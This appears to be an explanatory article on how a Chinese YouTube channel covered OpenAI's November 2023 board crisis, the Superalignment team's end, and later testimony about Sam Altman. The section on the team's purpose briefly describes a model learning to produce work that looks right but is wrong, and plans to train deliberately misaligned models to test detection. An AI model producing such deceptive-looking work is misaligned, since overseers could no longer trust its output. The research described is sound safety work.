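# How Dafei of Best Partners TV covered the OpenAI board crisis and the safety-team departures

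## The channel and the firing of Sam Altman in November 2023

Best Partners TV (最佳拍档) is a Chinese-language YouTube channel that explains news about artificial intelligence. Its host goes by Dafei (大飞). A typical video runs 10 to 20 minutes and retells an English-language interview or report in Chinese. The channel often covers OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, and several of its video titles call the company's leadership crisis of November 2023 gongdou (宫斗), "palace infighting". The word is associated with television costume dramas in which concubines and courtiers scheme for the emperor's favour. It became a common Chinese label for the five days in which OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back.

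The only evidence of what Dafei told viewers about OpenAI is the titles, dates and lengths of videos from May 2024 to April 2026. No transcripts have been found, nor any videos from November or December 2023. The later videos return to a dispute that is hard to follow without understanding OpenAI's unusual structure at the time.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, would benefit all of humanity. Donations could not cover the computing power this required, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could accept investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100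 times their stake, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

Control stayed with the nonprofit's board. Its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to the investors, and most of them had to be independent, which OpenAI defined as holding no equity in the company. The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology would not cover.

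Microsoft had put billions of dollars into this arrangement and had no vote in it. 蔡, 马 and 秦 (2023), in *OpenAI动荡背后的理想与现实* ("Ideals and reality behind the turmoil at OpenAI"), an article in the Chinese newspaper International Finance News, quoted OpenAI's own description of its structure from June 2023: Microsoft had no board seat and no control. They put Microsoft's holding at 49 percent. Microsoft itself said in December 2023 that it owned no part of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of the profits. On either description, the board could dismiss the chief executive without asking the company's largest backer. (OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement with a public benefit corporation in October 2025.)

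Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. Removing Altman required four votes. Neither he nor Brockman would vote for it, so the three outside directors needed the vote of Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

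### From the firing to the return

On Thursday, 16 November, Altman spoke at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco. That evening, by Brockman's account, Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon the next day. When Altman joined the video call on Friday, the whole board was there except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. A few minutes later Sutskever called Brockman to tell him about the firing and said that Brockman would lose his board seat but could keep his job. GZERO Media's *Ask ChatGPT* (2023), like some other early reports, described the two calls as a single meeting. In Brockman's account, which he published on the day of the firing, Sutskever told the two men separately. Sutskever's role in the calls did much to persuade the public that he led the revolt, although it shows only that he delivered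 the message.

OpenAI published the board's announcement during the calls or just after they ended, before dawn on Saturday in Beijing. The directors wrote that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered their ability to carry out their responsibilities. They gave no example, then or in the days that followed, an omission the Columbia Journalism Review noted in its summary of the affair.

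Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers left too. At a staff meeting on Friday, an employee asked Sutskever whether this was a coup. According to The Information, a technology news site, he replied that people could call it that, and he understood why, but he disagreed. He said the board had done its duty to the nonprofit's mission of building AGI that benefits everyone. He conceded that the way the board removed Altman was "not ideal".

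Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed for Altman's return. Murati, whom the board had just appointed, was among them. The talks failed on Sunday night, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft, which gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go if they quit.

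On Monday, 20 November, OpenAI staff threatened in an open letter to the board to follow Altman to Microsoft unless every director resigned and the company reinstated him and Brockman. By the end of the day, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Sutskever, a director whose vote had made the firing possible three days earlier. He wrote on X that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions and had never meant to harm OpenAI. He published no detailed explanation that week of either his vote or his decision to sign.

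Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, a Fortune newsletter of that Monday, noted that Elon Musk was for once on the sidelines. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, and Sutskever gave his sworn account of the firing as part of that lawsuit in October 2025.

Shear held the job for about two days. According to press reports, he threatened to resign if the board could not show him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at that point. Bajekal and Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME that Altman spent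 a few hours over Thanksgiving, two days later, with one of the directors who had fired and reinstated him; this was D'Angelo.

Sutskever's position was less clear. When Altman formally resumed his post on 29 November, he wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will and that the two were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI. That work included leading the Superalignment team with Jan Leike. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to study how to make AI systems act as intended even when they are much smarter than people, and dissolved it in May 2024.

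### What Chinese-language audiences heard

The board gave no reason for firing Altman, so commentators in many languages offered their own. Two Chinese-language accounts from the end of that week differed widely in emphasis.

On 25 November, the Chinese service of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle published an explanation of the firing that centred on fear of the technology. DW (2023) began with a Reuters report that OpenAI researchers had written to the board shortly before the firing to warn of a powerful discovery that might threaten humanity. The article then reported that Sutskever worried AI would become uncontrollable and disliked Altman's strategy of building it into as many applications as possible. It said he was particularly troubled by some of the products OpenAI had shown at its first developer conference in early November. A viewer who knew only this account would have seen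 the firing as Sutskever's attempt, out of fear, to stop Altman from selling AI.

Parts of it are weak. Reuters relied on two unnamed people for the letter, and The Verge, an American technology site, reported the same day that, according to its own source, the board had never received such a letter. DW supported its account of Sutskever's fears by quoting a blog post from the summer, in which he wrote that humans would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. But that post announced the Superalignment team. Sutskever and Leike published it on OpenAI's website, as company policy, with a promise of computing power to work on the problem. The post is good evidence that Sutskever took the danger seriously, but it does little to show a break with Altman, who was running the company that made the promise.

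蔡 and colleagues, writing on 27 November, paid more attention to power. They called the affair gongdou and a "coup" (政变), and remarked that hardly any other company in business history could have had four chief executives in five days. That count includes Altman twice, since he held the job at both the start and the end. They focused largely on Nadella. By their timeline, he first said that he had known nothing and would keep working with OpenAI. When the talks collapsed, he offered Altman and Brockman jobs at Microsoft, while remaining open to Altman's return to OpenAI and calling for changes in its governance. They called this a "perfect performance" that had won Microsoft the most it could get, and asked whether the company would now seek a board seat. Two days later, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat.

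But in the same article, 蔡 and colleagues also wrote that although the palace drama was over for the moment, the clash of ideals and the dispute over which route to take were not. They wondered whether the scales must eventually tip to one side, and whether the founders' wish for humanity to benefit could still come true. Chinese coverage could thus treat the crisis as both gongdou and a conflict of principle, so the word "gongdou" in a title, including Dafei's, is weak evidence that a commentator saw only personal ambition.

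### The denial from inside OpenAI

Before these articles appeared, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had rejected the safety explanation. On 18 November, the day after the firing, he sent employees a memo that soon reached the press. He wrote that he and his colleagues had spoken with the board several times and could say "definitively" that it had not acted over malfeasance or over anything to do with the company's financial, business, safety, or security and privacy practices. He called the cause a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. When Shear took over, he wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, and that he would not have accepted the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

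These two statements are the best evidence from that week about the board's motive, since both men had talked to the directors. But neither man was disinterested, because Lightcap wanted Altman back and had customers and staff to calm, and Shear had to hold the company together. Their wording also rules out less than it seems to. A board with no complaint about any particular safety practice could still conclude that it cannot oversee a chief executive whose word it does not trust, and this board's job was to oversee the safe development of AGI. The directors' phrase about their responsibilities fits that reading, but it also fits others, including a simple struggle over who ran the company. In November 2023 nobody outside the boardroom could tell which reading was right, and Toner did not give her public account until 2024.

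Chinese-speaking audiences continued to hear the simpler story, that OpenAI had split over safety and commercial interest, after the denial in Lightcap's memo. In a programme on Taiwan's National Education Radio, apparently from January 2024, two months after the memo, the journalism lecturer 黃兆徽 interviewed the AI entrepreneur 程世嘉 about the affair. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *ChatGPT 之父奧特曼的 Open AI 經營權大戰,凸顯 AI 發展路線的兩難*, the notes for the programme, describes a fight for control of the company that exposed a dilemma over the route AI should take. It identifies the key cause as the difficulty of balancing all-out development against the reduction of risk.

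## The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024

On 18 May 2024, about a day after the news broke, Best Partners TV published an 11-minute video about the end of the Superalignment team. In the title, Dafei said that OpenAI had dissolved the team and asked whether GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, was still safe. Without a transcript, it is unclear how he explained the team's work, what he thought of Sutskever and Leike, or how he answered the question. Although he linked the team's end to GPT's safety, the team did not work on the ChatGPT that his viewers were using.

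### What the team was for

OpenAI launched the team in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI warned at the time that the power of such AI "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", a warning Quartz later quoted.

In 2023, the usual method of alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as intended, depended on human judgment. People compared a model's answers, and OpenAI trained the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who can't follow a very long computer program can only reward what looks right, so a model may learn to produce work that looks right but is wrong.

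The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, run it on a great deal of computing power, and use it to align stronger systems. Because that first system would need checking, the team wanted AI tools to help people evaluate difficult work, and methods for finding harmful reasoning inside a model. It also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its tests caught them.

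The team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong one in place of the superhuman AI. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers where they differed from the weaker model's, it usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, rather than just matching the weaker model. Weak supervision had brought out a good part of GPT-4's ability. GPT-4 did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

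### The promise of computing power

Experiments like this take a lot of computing power, and OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of what it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. The amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the new total. The announcement also gave no yearly amounts.

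Chinese coverage almost immediately took up the question of whether the team had received its promised share of computing power. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, carried a Chinese account saying that the team had received less than the promised 20 percent and that the promise was partly 画大饼 ("drawing a big pie", a colloquial phrase for an empty promise). The account attributed this claim to Leike, but he had written only that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and he gave no percentage.

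Other reporters soon supplied the missing evidence. Also on 18 May, TechCrunch cited a person on the team who said OpenAI had often refused the team's requests for even a fraction of the computing power it had promised. Three days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to 20 percent. All these people were anonymous, but their accounts agree with each other and with what Leike said publicly. OpenAI could argue that it still had time to deliver because the promise covered four years, but after ten months it had closed the team that was supposed to receive the computing power.

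### The resignations

Sutskever and Leike both resigned on Tuesday, 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. Sutskever had hardly appeared in public since he voted to fire Altman in November. Fortune (2024) recalled that people online had been asking "What did Ilya see?" ever since, hinting that a frightening discovery had turned him against Altman.

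Sutskever's farewell message did not support that idea. According to Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024), he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* said he had left "allegedly over similar concerns" to Leike's, though he had not said so himself. But friendly farewells from departing OpenAI staff were weak evidence at the time. The Coinlive account also described an agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, which required them to promise not to criticise the company or else give up their shares. Altman said on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause, and the company later released former employees from it. Nobody has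 shown that such an agreement shaped what Sutskever wrote.

The team had been losing people for months. Researcher William Saunders resigned in February. In April, according to The Information, OpenAI fired two more researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance and not on the Superalignment team, left the same month because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

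### Leike's criticism and OpenAI's reply

Leike explained why he left in a series of 13 posts on X on Friday, 17 May. Binance (2024), summarizing a report by the Chinese news service PANews, dated the posts to 18 May because it was close to midnight in Beijing when he began. He wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ...". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a "breaking point", and that in the past few months his team had found it harder and harder to get its research done. He wanted OpenAI to spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society.

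Leike co-led the team, so he knew firsthand what it had asked for and what it had received. He was also a manager arguing for his own field, and his posts contained no figures. But he had publicly called on the board to resign during the November boardroom fight, so it would be hard to dismiss him as someone who had been on the losing side.

Altman replied the same day, agreeing with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and saying it was committed to doing it. On Saturday he and Brockman published a longer reply. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI, had laid foundations for releasing powerful systems safely, and was willing to delay models that did not meet its safety standards. They added that nobody had a proven playbook for reaching AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called the statement "lengthy but ultimately vague". That is fair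 on Leike's main concern, because Altman and Brockman did not address his complaint about computing power. Their reply appeared around midnight in Beijing, when Dafei's video of 18 May was probably already out.

OpenAI explained the team's closure by saying that it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams, and that this change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of alignment research. If OpenAI's dates are right, it had started to break up the team before the two leaders resigned, and the reorganisation may have been one of their reasons for leaving.

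There is a reasonable argument for spreading safety researchers across other teams. Those who work alongside a model's builders can influence how they train it, while a separate group may write papers that its colleagues ignore. But a separate group can have its own budget and a leader who defends it. Researchers spread across other teams depend on managers who have models to finish, and Leike had complained that OpenAI put products first.

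Some critics thought the team had been worrying about the wrong thing. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have overestimated the risk of AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Leike on X that someone should have the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone urgently worked out how to control AI much smarter than people. If superintelligence was decades away, devoting a fifth of the company's computing power to controlling it would be a poor use of scarce machines. Progress since then has weakened this argument, and OpenAI's leaders do not rely on it. In "An Alien Mind", an essay on OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, discusses the challenge of keeping increasingly capable AI aligned and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

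### Was GPT still safe?

Dafei's question mixes two kinds of safety. One is whether ChatGPT would give dangerous instructions, make things up or help a criminal, which people using it in May 2024 needed to know. OpenAI teams other than Superalignment handled most of this. The Safety Systems team worked on the models then in use, and the Preparedness team tested new ones for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Closing the Superalignment team removed none of ChatGPT's protections, so GPT was about as safe on the day Dafei's video came out as it had been a week earlier.

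ChatGPT was not necessarily very safe, however. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued on 22 May that every advanced AI system then available was misaligned to some degree. For example, it said, OpenAI could not reliably prevent GPT-4 from hacking secure computer systems. On this view, the fault that the Superalignment team feared in future systems already existed in current products, but did less damage because the models were less capable. Leike had also described the practical task in 2023 as aligning the next generation of GPT, a much easier problem than aligning a vastly superior mind. The team's research was therefore likely to matter for ChatGPT eventually, but not immediately.

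Better grounds for worry about GPT itself came out later and concerned a different team. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the Preparedness team's tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet the May launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but said it had not cut corners. OpenAI normally describes its safety tests in a "system card", but it did not publish the one for GPT-4o until August, about three months after people had started using the model.

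The most accurate short answer to Dafei's question was that dissolving the team changed little for GPT as it stood but could make later models less safe. The video's title does not distinguish between current and later models. It is unknown whether Dafei did so in the video, though 11 minutes was long enough to explain the difference.

### Where the people and the work went

Before the end of May, Leike joined Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. There he continued his research on supervising models stronger than their supervisors. Fortune (2024) suggested that distrust of Altman and OpenAI might be helping competitors such as Anthropic recruit AI researchers. Schulman followed Leike to Anthropic in August, less than three months after taking over alignment research at OpenAI.

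In June, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune that the founders called safe superintelligence "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap". They intended to sell nothing until they had built it. This plan removed the pressure to ship products that Leike had complained about, but Sutskever was still trying to build superintelligence.

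In late May, OpenAI formed a board committee, with Altman as one of its members, to review the company's safety practices and make recommendations within 90 days. Windows Central's *OpenAI forms a new safety team led by CEO Sam Altman* presented it as the replacement for the Superalignment team, but the committee did no alignment research. Altman left it in September 2024.

That same month OpenAI created a mission alignment team under the researcher Joshua Achiam. In a July 2026 list of departures from OpenAI's safety leadership, Gizmodo called it the apparent successor of the Superalignment team, but the two were similar mostly in name. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the new team's purpose was to promote the company's stated mission, which is quite different from finding ways to control a superhuman machine. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026,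 moved its seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. The closure is weak evidence about how much technical alignment research OpenAI still does, and the company's alignment blog shows that such research continues.

Later changes affected teams whose work was closer to the products. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. In early October, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported that David Robinson, who led the group that writes the system cards, had also left. The article, 程浅's *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！* (2026) ("OpenAI's safety team keeps quaking!"), compared the cards to nutrition labels, which few people read but which have to be there. Robinson had given no public reason for leaving.

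OpenAI also dismissed three employees around that time, including Jasmine Wang, who worked on alignment. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, allegedly by sharing confidential material with outside organisations that evaluate AI safety. The three responded with a joint open letter, according to 机器之心 (2026), another Chinese technology outlet. No video by Dafei about these dismissals or the mission alignment team has been found.

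## Later accounts of why the board acted, from June 2024 on

On 2 June 2024, Best Partners TV published a video about an interview with Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman. The interview, her first long public account of the decision, had come out five days earlier on the podcast The TED AI Show. Over the next two years, Dafei made several more videos about the firing, usually within days of a new English-language account. The video titles show which accounts he used but not which details he passed on.

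### Toner's account

Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported Toner's claim that Altman had for years been withholding information from the board, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". Toner said he had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but the four directors eventually could no longer believe what he told them. She denied the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened them.

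Some of her examples are stronger than others. The one that made headlines was that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. But OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a minor research preview, and software developers had been using a closely related model for months, so a chief executive could honestly have thought the launch too small to report.

Toner also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said he owned the fund only on paper, because this was the quickest way to set it up, and earned nothing from it. Even if that is right, the directors needed to know about it to judge whether it created a conflict of interest. Altman gave up control of the fund in spring 2024.

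Her most serious example concerned safety. She said Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well those processes worked or what to change. She gave no details in the interview.

Toner's last example concerned her own place on the board. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board, while they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. In March 2024 Altman had acknowledged a dispute with a former director, saying he should have handled it "with more grace and care", but he did not name Toner or admit to lying.

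Hetzner noted that Toner's criticism could easily be dismissed as sour grapes from someone who had lost. But in an Economist article published shortly before the interview, she and Tasha McCauley argued that self-governance at AI companies "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They used this pressure to explain why a board like theirs could not keep control of a company like OpenAI. Their complaint about Altman himself was that he had misled them.

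### The new board's reply

Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that he was disappointed that Toner was revisiting the matter. He relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI had summarised in March 2024. According to that summary, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted because trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

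The lawyers found that the directors had been entitled to fire Altman but that his conduct had not required it. They also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer the concerns. Taylor and Larry Summers wrote in The Economist that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact, but their account covers only his dealings with the new board.

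This is the firmest denial on record that safety was the reason. Its weakness is that the board that kept Altman commissioned the review and OpenAI published only a summary. Sutskever later testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since both give loss of trust as the main reason the board acted. The review rules out concern about the safety of OpenAI's products as the board's reason, while Toner complained about what Altman told the board about the company's safety checks. Lightcap's memo of November 2023 had not ruled out such a complaint, and Toner was the first director to make it publicly.

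### Palace drama and whistleblowing

On 25 June 2024 Dafei began a series retelling Bloomberg's podcast about OpenAI. The podcast's fifth episode covers the firing, but it is unclear whether his series got that far. If it did, his English source already used the palace imagery. In *OpenAI Part 5*, Huet describes Altman as occupying "the throne" while a "powerful and mysterious board" governs him. The episode's subtitle, "Beware the Ides of November", compares the firing to the assassination of Julius Caesar. Yet Huet also examines Altman's history of broken promises and alleged manipulation, which is similar to what Toner complained about.

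Chinese writers have used gongdou just as loosely. Sichuan University Library (2025), in slides on OpenAI's history, calls the firing the first season of gongdou and the end of the Superalignment team the second. The slides still include the review's finding about trust and the promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power.

Dafei described Sutskever very differently on 5 July, calling him an AI whistleblower in the title of a video about an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who by then ran Microsoft's consumer AI business. There was little public evidence for this at the time, since Sutskever had not accused OpenAI of anything and had left with a friendly message. The label suited Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders better, because both had signed an open letter in June calling for AI companies to let employees warn the public about risks.

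The label was more apt than outsiders could have known in 2024, because Sutskever had secretly compiled evidence against Altman, the chief executive, and sent it to the directors who could remove him. But his warning was mainly about Altman's honesty and management, not the danger of AI.

### Sutskever under oath

That evidence became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Lawyers questioned Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025, and parts of his testimony became public about a month later. Dafei's video followed on 5 November. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, includes his answers about the plan to remove Altman, the evidence for it and the days after the firing.

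Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not been planning it, because it was not feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. This changed when several directors left for unrelated reasons. Removing Altman would have taken five votes at the start of 2023, when the board had nine members, but only four by the autumn. The board's changing membership therefore explains much of the timing of the firing, so there is less need to attribute it to a sudden discovery or an alarming product launch in November.

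Sutskever told the outside directors about his concerns, and one or more of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo, which on its first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He wrote a second memo criticising Greg Brockman.

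The title of Dafei's video refers to 62 pages, but the memo has 52. Dafei probably meant the court file of testimony. The full transcript runs to more than 350 pages, though only excerpts became public. The number may also be a slip for 52. The extra ten pages are unlikely to be the memo on Brockman, because Musk's lawyers had not received a copy when they questioned Sutskever, and its length was not public.

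Sutskever said he and his fellow directors had "rushed" the process, and he blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way about the firing, but more than 700 of them threatened to leave.

He said he resigned in May 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. This does not support the common assumption that he left for the same reasons as Jan Leike, but he was giving a lawyer a short answer and may have had other reasons. He still held a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Those ties gave him a reason to be lenient toward OpenAI, so they do not explain why he stood by his accusations against Altman.

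### How good was the evidence?

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo, and much of its other content, came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. For example, Sutskever wrote that the start-up investment firm Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of his previous job for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has denied that the firm fired Altman and says it asked Altman to choose between running the firm and running OpenAI.

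OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo and asked Sutskever whether he had spoken to the other people it mentioned. He repeatedly answered that he had not. When she asked why, he said that it had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed what Murati told him. He now thinks secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to some of these people, but he did not know whether they had.

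This weakens the case for firing Altman so quickly more than the case that he was dishonest. Screenshots of messages are more direct evidence than an anecdote about someone's previous job, and Sutskever also testified from direct experience that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether that amounted to lying. The question is fair because a manager who avoids conflict may tell two people what each wants to hear without meaning to deceive either. But directors who depend on such a manager for information have much the same problem whether or not the manager means to deceive.

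Murati's conduct made the evidence harder to use. She accepted the role of interim chief executive and then joined the push for Altman's return. She had supplied most of the screenshots, but she said nothing to employees who wanted to know what Altman had done wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, argues that this silence doomed the board and that the firing would have succeeded if those involved had explained themselves from the start. This is plausible, but it assumes that the memo would have convinced staff.

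### Anthropic and the safety movement

Some people inside and outside OpenAI had blamed the firing on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. Many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. They believed that directors sympathetic to the movement had tried to seize or slow down OpenAI. During the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded AI safety research, and about its connections to Anthropic.

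The testimony about Anthropic gives this theory some support. Sutskever said that on the weekend after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other first. He joined a call on which Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, expressed excitement and raised practical obstacles. The Information noted that the deal might have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, but the talks ended very quickly. Toner disputes his account, according to Mowshowitz.

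Even if Sutskever remembered it correctly, the proposal came after the firing, so it is poor evidence of why the board acted. His role is a bigger problem for the theory. In testimony for the 2026 trial, Toner said that a starting point for the firing was Sutskever's decision to confide in her, as Fortune (2026) reported. But he had not often spoken with Toner or McCauley in 2023. He and Toner were the two directors most often cast as allies on AI safety, yet they had been at odds only weeks before they voted together. He thought her paper praising Anthropic was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he had supported removing her from the board.

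They also disagreed about the mission. In a meeting after the firing, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his own answer at the time was "definitely" no. This was the closest the directors came to openly choosing between the company and its mission, and the choice arose from the crisis the firing had caused.

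### The disputed safety reviews

Mowshowitz concludes that the firing was mostly about ordinary business issues, not AI safety. *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, similarly describes the crisis as a failure of governance rather than an ideological dispute. Both are right about most of the memo, but one section concerned a safety review.

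The section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive and lawyer at OpenAI, thought about the Deployment Safety Board. This joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee reviewed models before release. Keach Hagey, a journalist who wrote a book about Altman, reported that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for GPT-4 Turbo to go through this review. When Murati checked with Kwon, he did not know where Altman had got that impression.

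OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo commercially in early November 2023, so the dispute was about whether a product had to pass a safety check before reaching customers. When questioned, however, Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also did not know whether Altman had wanted it to, although he had thought so in 2023.

In a second case, Altman told the board in late 2022 that the joint committee had approved three somewhat controversial changes to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Her 2024 interview lacked this kind of example. This case is stronger than the GPT-4 Turbo one because a director could compare what Altman had said with what the committee had done.

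Dafei returned to the subject on 12 April 2026 with a video about a New Yorker investigation of Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had published it six days earlier, using internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The Trichordist's summary, *@RonanFarrow and @AndrewMarantz*, says the memos compiled by Sutskever and others alleged that Altman had made misleading statements, particularly on safety and governance. Another summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, says the memos ran to roughly seventy pages, including Slack messages and personnel documents. That fits the 52 pages in the deposition if the seventy include the memo on Brockman.

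According to the same summary, Sutskever told a director that he did not think Altman should have his "finger on the button". The remark explains why complaints about office politics could matter so much to someone worried about superintelligence. If OpenAI was going to build a machine that could endanger everyone, the honesty of the person in charge of it was a safety question. By 2025 Sutskever sounded resigned, testifying that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that the choice will be like choosing between politicians.

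### Altman's defence and the Musk trial

On 30 April 2026, in the first week of the trial in Musk's lawsuit, Dafei published a video giving Altman and Brockman's side. Altman had already accepted part of the criticism in a January 2025 essay, where he called the episode a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself. He has not accepted that he systematically deceived the board. Others at OpenAI have defended his character more warmly. After the deposition came out, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, predicted that history would find Altman "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most", in a post that Mowshowitz quotes and rejects.

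Musk presented the dispute to the jury in Oakland as one between safety and commercialization. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he cast himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission and accused Altman and Brockman of betraying it. Altman answered that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Musk also owned a competing AI company, which is a reason to be wary of his account.

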